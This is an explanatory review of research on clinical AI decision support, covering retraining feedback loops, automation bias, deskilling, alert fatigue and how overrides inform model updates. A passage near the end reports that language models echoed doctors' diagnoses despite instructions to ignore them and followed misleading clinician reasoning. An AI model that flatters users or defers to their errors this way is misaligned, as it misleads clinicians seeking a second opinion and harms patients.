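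The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), covers 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston. Across its scenarios, one retraining cut the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) by 9% to 39% of its original value.

A hospital can have this problem even if it never retrains a model. In another simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers then built a new model to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths, so the new model learned from altered records too. Its specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been.

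A Toronto study gives a less alarming estimate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers used these results to choose realistic values for a simulation. In the case closest to the hospital's experience, they assumed that an alert saved the patient 10% of the time. Each retraining reduced the model's accuracy score by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up.

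Those values came from a tool in daily use, so the Toronto result is probably the better guide to what one retraining would do on an ordinary ward. But it comes from a single hospital, and a model that prevented more harm would degrade more when retrained.

Scotland's national health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a tool that estimates people's risk of emergency admission to hospital. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see scores from version 3 when researchers developed version 4. Some patients in the new training data may therefore have stayed out of hospital because of the old scores.

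Mistaken acceptances cause the opposite error. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the software, the diagnosis enters the patient's record, and the next model is trained on it as if it were correct. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation in which clinicians accepted every label the model gave, and false positives increased as the model was retrained. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can end up predicting its own earlier outputs.

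### Getting evidence the software hasn't shaped

A hospital has to show dropped advice again occasionally to find out whether it was right to drop it. The vaccine model hid about 2,600 reminders a week. If the software showed a random 5% of them, clinicians would see about 130 extra reminders a week. At the response rate in the original test, they would respond to about one every three weeks. If their habits had changed and they now responded to 5%, they would respond to six or seven a week, and the hospital would soon notice. When the hospital retrained the model, it could count each of these reminders 20 times, to represent itself and the 19 others that stayed hidden.

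Showing a few extra reminders takes little effort and is harmless. Correcting for prevented harm is harder because it requires data on patients whose caregivers did not see the model's predictions. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that developers need recent data of this kind to update a model safely. They could use records from before the launch, but these go out of date as treatments and patients change. They could also withhold the predictions from a random group of patients, but *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* warns that this may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the tool. Withholding predictions would be easy to justify for a vaccine reminder but hard for a sepsis alert that works.

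Developers can instead remove the doubtful cases before retraining. In Toronto, Colacci and colleagues left out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the bias. But some of those alerts were false alarms, while others led to care that prevented deterioration. Removing both groups also removes the examples that could teach the model to raise fewer false alarms.

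Vaid and colleagues tried removing every patient for whom staff had acted on a prediction, and separately tried telling the model which patients these were. Neither method fully restored the model's performance. Both require a record of what staff did in response to each prediction, which hospitals often don't keep. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking these patients promptly.

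Someone should also regularly review the advice that the software has stopped giving. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing its current recommendations with clinical guidelines and testing dropped recommendations on held-out cases. Their simplest safeguard is to weight responses by experience or credentials and watch whether the recommendations drift towards easier treatments. For now, such weighting seems wiser than estimating a doctor's capability from her agreement with the model, because her credentials don't depend on whether she agrees. The weekly list of withheld alerts proposed in Taiwan would be more useful if it went to a pharmacist as well as to the doctor who tends to refuse them.

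The software can also support clinicians who lack confidence. In the heart-failure case, Singh and colleagues would have it show the nurse practitioner that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within safe limits, along with a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. He might then start the drug himself. If he still refuses, his reason will probably be more informative about the recommendation than his first refusal was.

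## Why people accept wrong recommendations

Caregivers also accept recommendations they should have refused. One reason is automation bias, or relying too heavily on a system, which leads to two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of commission if she gives the recommended eight units of insulin to a man she knows has hardly eaten. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a patient with sepsis because no alert appeared. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the two errors in much the same way. An override can prevent only errors of commission, because an error of omission involves no recommendation to refuse.

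Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right. A complacent nurse gives a patient the recommended eight units of insulin without looking at his lunch tray, while a nurse with automation bias may see that the tray is still full and give the insulin anyway. The log would look the same in both cases.

### Why checking lapses

*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and argued that complacency and bias both come from how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

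Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to properly check an insulin dose recommended by software. If one dose in five is wrong, she finds an error for every ten minutes of checking, on average. If one in 100 is wrong, she finds one for every 200 minutes, which she could have spent with other patients. As the software improves, each check is less likely to find an error, so it is reasonable for her to check less often. But a wrong dose is just as dangerous when errors are rare, and she can't tell beforehand which dose is wrong.

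Earlier reviews linked over-reliance to complex tasks, heavy mental load and advice that is hard to verify, according to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. All three increase the effort needed to check a recommendation.

### Doctors who got wrong answers from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using large language models and judging their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. Half of the doctors got unaltered suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in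 both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases was probably nearly 30 points.

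However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. In three cases, the doctors with flawed advice both lost a correct suggestion and received a misleading one, so their scores combine the two effects. The 14-point gap therefore probably overstates how much worse doctors do with a faulty model than with no model.

A later experiment can separate these effects, because doctors answered each question alone before they saw any advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After answering, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected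 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors gave up their right answer in 17 of these (35%), and nearly always when they thought a citation supported CORA.

| Did the doctor think a citation supported CORA's answer? | Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer |
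|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These doctors took care to check the sources, and a supporting source was usually a good sign. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But relying on sources misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, though, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more believable anyway and would have persuaded some doctors without any citation. The numbers in the right-hand column are also small.

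A person can agree with a wrong answer without having been swayed by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong when working without the AI, and only the other 12 had changed from right to wrong.

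The pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so when they gave up 12 right answers, they lost at least 31% of them, close to the 35% in the CORA experiment. The AI's mistakes did little damage overall because they were rare. With its help, pathologists changed 477 diagnoses from wrong to right.

People also have much less reason to suspect a system that is wrong in 2% of cases than one that is wrong in half. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how readily a clinician accepts a rare mistake, even though they overestimate how many patients such mistakes would reach.

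### Nurses and nursing students

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses tested 59 registered nurses and nine doctors in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). Each read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The model's answers were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted or rejected each answer, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

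Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. The 50% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones. So they had some sense that the wrong recommendations were worse, but often accepted them anyway.

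Beebe, the cancer nurse in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert she doubted because she believed hospital rules required it. Participants in this experiment faced no such rule. They gained ten points for rejecting a wrong recommendation and lost ten for accepting one, yet they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. So fear of discipline can't fully explain why nurses follow advice they doubt.

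This pilot study has clear weaknesses. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. Most nurses also don't make this kind of diagnosis on their own, so the cases tested them on a task outside much of their usual work.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger study by Morey, Rayo and Woods that used a task closer to nursing. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses looked at the vital signs, test results and other details of ten patients and rated how worried they were about each, from 0 to 10. Some saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care. Accurate estimates improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but when the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. Almost all the participants were students,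 and experienced nurses might be better at resisting a bad estimate.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which a mixed group of 223 health professionals was significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than with no AI.

### What clinicians miss when the software gives no advice

Simulations of software that withholds doubtful advice usually assume that people who get no advice decide as they would without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states.

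The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. They judged the first three cases without AI. In the next six, a trained risk model scored the likelihood of each condition. The researchers randomly chose some clinicians to see all the scores. For the others, they hid the wrong scores, along with a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

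| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed needed treatments (errors of omission) just as often as when they saw the wrong scores. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a missing score was not evidence about whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was unlikely, or the conditions with visible scores may have drawn their attention away from the others.

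Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could have contributed to the later errors, but it wouldn't explain why hiding the scores eliminated one kind of error and left the other. For a patient with pneumonia, a missed antibiotic may be worse than an unneeded one, so a hospital that plans to hide doubtful advice should test which errors its staff make when the advice is missing.

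### Experience helps, but only partly

In the best-known older experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

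| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the gap between the columns includes both the loss of helpful advice and the effect of bad advice.

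Jabbour and colleagues found a similar pattern by profession. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among doctors. The researchers suggest that people who normally work under a doctor's supervision may be less confident in their own judgement, or more used to agreeing with someone else's diagnosis. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before lost 9 points, compared with 12 for those who hadn't. But the experienced users were older and more often doctors, so familiarity with the software may not explain even that small difference. The study was too small to test any of these subgroups formally.

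Decision support seems most useful in clinics with few specialists, but the staff there are probably the least able to recognize a wrong recommendation.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct recommendations. In a 2024 trial, 50 US doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors who had GPT-4 may have dismissed its answers, while others may not have known how to get good answers from it.

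When a system is usually right, ignoring it can cause more errors than trusting it. In the CORA experiment, doctors failed to adopt right advice at almost the same rate as they gave in to wrong advice (36% and 35%), but they had far more chances to make the first mistake. They kept a wrong answer, or at least did not adopt CORA's right one, in 61 decisions, and gave up a right answer because of CORA's wrong advice in 17. A hospital that worried only about automation bias would have missed most of these mistakes, though the counts don't measure how much harm each one does.

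Seeing a system make a mistake can make people more likely to reject its recommendations. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes this loss of trust as algorithm aversion, which can occur even if the algorithm still outperforms humans. In one experiment it cites, participants became much less willing to rely on a model after seeing it err, though it had done better than they had. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect because they cause alert fatigue.

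A hard case gives a clinician more reason to rely on the software and makes its recommendation harder to check. Yet in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, participants reported less trust in the advice on cases they found difficult. Both may be true, because people can accept advice they distrust, as the nurses did. The pilot can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the group given 45 seconds per case saw different cases from the group with no time limit.

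Evidence from working clinics about copying is less worrying than evidence from written cases. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the unsafe advice in the red alerts that experts reviewed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This suggests that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the classifier looked for differences across all the notes, so it could easily have missed a few in which a doctor had copied a serious mistake.

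### Loss of skill

People can override bad advice only if they can still recognize it. Skills fade without practice, and software that does part of a job reduces that practice. The software could also teach doctors by pointing out things they would have missed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies outside medicine have suggested both effects.

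Researchers studied doctors in Poland who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious areas on the video while the doctor works. They compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres adopted such a system. The sample included 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors, The Decoder reports.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

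The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. It also covered only one AI system. Because all the doctors were experienced, it can't show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start and may never acquire the skill.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing suspicious areas marked on the screen may search less actively when the marks are gone. That would be complacency carried over from one examination to another, and it might pass quickly once the doctor worked without AI. Lost skill would take longer to recover. Following the same doctors for several weeks after switching off the AI would help to distinguish the two.

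Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend monitoring doctors' performance and having them practise regularly without AI. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, practising without it on real patients gives some patients a worse examination. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, but it would test only whether a doctor notices a growth on the screen, not how well she moves the camera to look for it.

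### Explanations

Explanations often fail to help clinicians catch wrong recommendations, though they should make checking easier by letting a clinician look for a flaw in the reasoning without working through the whole case. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the Ohio study, some participants also saw notes on the data relevant to the patient's condition. These notes had very little influence, even when they contradicted the AI's estimate, which appeared as a solid red bar that Rayo said "swept everything else away".

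Explanations written by language models have had more mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each diagnosed 20 cases with scans.

| What the model showed | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
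|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right, but its advantage was not significant in cases where all three formats were right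 or all three were wrong.

The effect of the ranked list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon, and a list of five ought to encourage that. But radiologists who saw the list mostly followed its first entry when it was wrong. The list may have looked as if someone had already weighed the alternatives for them. Or the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been especially convincing, because the model made different mistakes in each format.

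### Warnings about confidence, and training

Telling doctors how much to trust each answer has worked better in at least one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an experiment in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

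Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the 14 points that doctors lost to flawed advice in the Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The lights give doctors a reason to check some answers more carefully than others, as the attention account implies they should. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

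This remedy depends on the three models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees wrong advice with a green light beside it. In the CORA experiment, doctors gave up most of their right answers when a citation appeared to support a wrong one, which suggests that a green light could also lead doctors to accept wrong advice.

Accepting wrong recommendations remains a serious problem even among trained doctors. A course can teach them that a model makes mistakes without helping them recognize a particular mistake. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on the models' abilities, writing prompts and evaluating output, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any.

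### Whose judgement should come first

Another remedy is for the clinician to write down her own answer before seeing the software's. She can then compare the two, and is less likely to start from the software's answer and adjust it too little, an error called anchoring.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), varied whether the doctor or the model answered first in a study of 70 US doctors using a specially prompted version of GPT-4. In one group, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, doctors answered first and then pasted the case and their answers into the model. In both groups, the model could produce a summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

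Doctors scored 85% when they used the model first and 82% when they recorded their own judgement first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors scored 8.9% higher when they used the model first. So recording their own judgement first had no measurable benefit and may have worsened the most practical decisions.

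That result doesn't show that answering first would fail to protect doctors from wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The model alone scored 87%, well above the doctors' 75%, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. A fair test would use cases the model gets wrong, and compare doctors who answer before seeing its advice with doctors who see the advice first. In the CORA experiment, doctors always answered first and still gave up 35% of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell whether answering first kept that figure from being higher.

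Everett and colleagues also found that the model was influenced by the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered before the doctor and 48% of the time when it answered after, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get back a version of her own opinion and become more confident in it without good reason.

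*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same problem across a wider range of models. The study tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. Expert reasoning made every variant more likely to include the right diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models repeated what the expert had written. Misleading reasoning made 14 of the 21 variants significantly worse. The average loss was smaller, at 5.4 points, but it occurred in the cases where the clinician most needed disagreement.

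It is better for the clinician and the model to answer separately, with neither seeing the other's answer until both are recorded. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds instead of 631), though the difference may be due to chance. An extra minute is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis but far too long for every routine drug alert.

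## How overrides and acceptances stop carrying information

Hospitals use overrides and acceptances to judge the advice, and developers train software on them. Both uses work only if people respond differently to wrong advice than to right advice.

### What makes a response informative

Overrides and acceptances are informative if people override wrong advice more often than right advice. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A careful nurse overrides 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, which is 18 wrong and 24 right. An override from her therefore raises the chance that the advice is wrong from 20% to 43% (18 of 42). She accepts the other 58 recommendations, of which only two are wrong, so an acceptance lowers the chance to about 3%.

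If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a caregiver who overrides 90% of both the right and the wrong ones rejects 18 wrong recommendations and 72 right ones. The chance that a recommendation he overrode was wrong is 18 in 90, or 20%, the same as before he responded. If another caregiver accepts all 100, her acceptances are just as uninformative, because 20 of them are of wrong recommendations.

| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Chance of error after an override | Chance of error after an acceptance |
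|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful nurse | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Nurse who overrides nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Nurse who accepts everything | 0% | 0% | No overrides | 20% |

How much a reviewer can learn from an override depends on the ratio of the nurse's override rate for wrong recommendations to her rate for correct ones. The careful nurse overrides 90% of wrong recommendations and 30% of correct ones, so her override triples the odds that a recommendation is wrong, raising the probability from 20% to 43%. Pooling her responses with those of less careful colleagues loses much of this information. If half the recommendations in a log were handled by her and half by the nurse who overrides nearly everything, the probability of error after an override in the pooled log is only 27%.

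When most alerts are wrong, acceptances can be more informative than overrides. In the Korean emergency department described earlier, about 7% of the sampled alerts were relevant to the patient. Doctors accepted 27 alerts, excluding overrides that the log had miscounted as acceptances, and 13 of those 27 (48%) were relevant.

### What researchers mean by alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for careless overrides, but researchers rarely define it precisely enough to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alert studies. Only one gave a measurable definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

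Ray and colleagues suggest checking for alert fatigue by comparing override rates across types of alert. People with alert fatigue should override all types at similar rates, because they no longer distinguish between them. In one study the review discusses, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, in which case making the severity clearer might help more than showing them fewer alerts. However, similar override rates could also mean that all the alerts are equally useless.

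The review proposes measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This reflects the problem more directly than a count of alerts, but it is untested. It would also miss alert fatigue in a hospital where staff had ignored the alerts from the first week, because there would be no fall to measure.

### Repeated alerts and habit

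In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which people receive more information than they can sort through. The other was desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The researchers used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders for care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

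The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, on average. They also accepted fewer when more of their reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

There was little sign of desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

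A clinician's first response to an alert was a good guide to what she would do when it came back.

| | Repeats overridden after she overrode the first | Repeats overridden after she accepted the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Drug alerts | 99.9% | 58.4% |

If a doctor overrides the same drug alert ten times for the same patient, her responses are closer to one opinion than to ten. A hospital that counts them separately will overestimate how much evidence it has against the alert. Her later overrides may still be correct, because a patient who has taken two drugs together safely for months can probably continue. But she may respond the same way after the patient's kidneys begin to fail, when the combination could be dangerous.

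The 99.9% figure looks less striking given that these clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall. Ancker and colleagues didn't check which overrides were appropriate, so the study shows that responses were predictable but not that they were wrong.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, several of whom described responding to alerts by habit. One said, "It's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel." Some had read an alert carefully the first time and afterwards recognized it by its title, colour or layout. This can save time without any loss, but one doctor said allergy and interaction alerts often looked the same. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, though the habit was likely to return.

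*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports that 55% of surveyed doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful. The researchers then removed about 13,000 less critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Doctors had probably been taking little notice of those alerts, so their overrides would have been poor evidence of whether a particular warning was right.

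### Busy periods and long shifts

Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year and how often they accepted alerts. But yearly totals are a poor measure of how busy a clinician is on a given night. The Australian doctors said alert fatigue was worse when they covered several wards after hours, late at night and at the end of a shift. It was also worse at the start of a shift, when they didn't yet know enough about the patients to respond properly. The same team's earlier review of 67 papers, *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025), also lists time of day, type of shift and workload among the factors that affect whether clinicians use such software.

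*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors in one unit of a hospital emergency department had access to SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, for four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later. Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, although expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

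Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. The decline could also reflect busier hours or patients for whom the doctors needed less help. The doctors still used the tool, and the odds of opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

The trial measured whether doctors opened the tool, so it provides no direct evidence about overrides. But if a hospital recorded unopened advice as refused, the software would seem to get worse towards the end of every shift even if its advice stayed the same. The log should therefore list unopened advice separately and record how long the caregiver had been at work.

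### Reasons chosen to get past the screen

When people override a recommendation, many of the reasons they choose from menus don't help reviewers tell a considered refusal from a habitual one. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason, in 43.9% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". Prescribers chose "other" in 98 cases but explained it in only 18 of them. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate.

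Overrides carry less information partly because of the menus of reasons that clinicians choose from. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019) found that many of the available reasons described an action to be taken later, such as lowering a dose or ordering a test. Others shifted responsibility to someone else, who often couldn't see the reason. The study found 177 different reasons across ten sites, and many had nothing to do with drug interactions, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

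At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. So for about four in five overrides, the record gives no reason beyond a doctor's approval. One of the Australian doctors said that nobody had explained how to respond to the alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense".

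Asking for a reason may still be useful when the answers are poor. Another of these doctors said that having to justify an override made people at least skim the alert. A hospital can also check whether doctors who chose "will monitor" followed through. If their patients are no more likely to get the relevant blood test than patients whose doctors chose another reason, then choosing "will monitor" is not evidence of extra monitoring.

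### Fear of blame

Researchers have studied the effect of blame much less than the effect of repeated alerts. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, mention medical and legal consequences among the concerns about disregarded alerts. The best accounts of how responsibility affects attention come from the Australian interviews. One doctor was grateful for alerts about the medicines patients take home, because a mistake there "is on you legally". Doctors gave lower priority to alerts that went to a whole team, and they clicked through automatically when someone else had told them to prescribe the drug.

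Personal responsibility can make people read more carefully, but it can also make them accept advice they believe is wrong, as Melissa Beebe did with the sepsis alert in Sacramento. Suppose the careful nurse becomes afraid of criticism and overrides half as often as before, so that she overrides 45% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice. When she overrides, the chance that the advice was wrong is still 43%. But her 79 acceptances now include 11 of wrong advice, so the chance that advice she accepts is wrong rises from 3% to 14%.

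In this example, a reviewer who reads the caregiver's overrides has fewer to learn from, but each is as informative as before. A developer who treats her acceptances as approval will be misled much more often. In practice, fear probably doesn't reduce all overrides equally. She might override only when she is surest, which would make each override more informative, or she might avoid any override that could annoy a senior colleague, whether or not the advice is right.

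### Penda's "left in red" rate

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to find out how often clinicians acted on AI Consult's red warnings. Korom and colleagues define this as the share of visits in which the model's final response in any category was red, so a warning doesn't count if the clinician's changes resolve it.

A clinician who overrides a warning may not have seen it, may have closed it without reading it, or may have read it and disagreed. The override rate combines all three behaviours, though only the last involves a judgement about the advice.

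Early in the rollout, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The model had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But warnings did not always appear then, and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw these. The left-in-red rate would count the visit the same whether the clinician had rejected the advice or never received it.

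At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved among clinicians who had the tool. The rate was about the same among clinicians whose tool ran in shadow mode, with its warnings hidden, so seeing the warnings seemed to make little difference. Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally of high quality, which made it worrying that clinicians so often left them unresolved.

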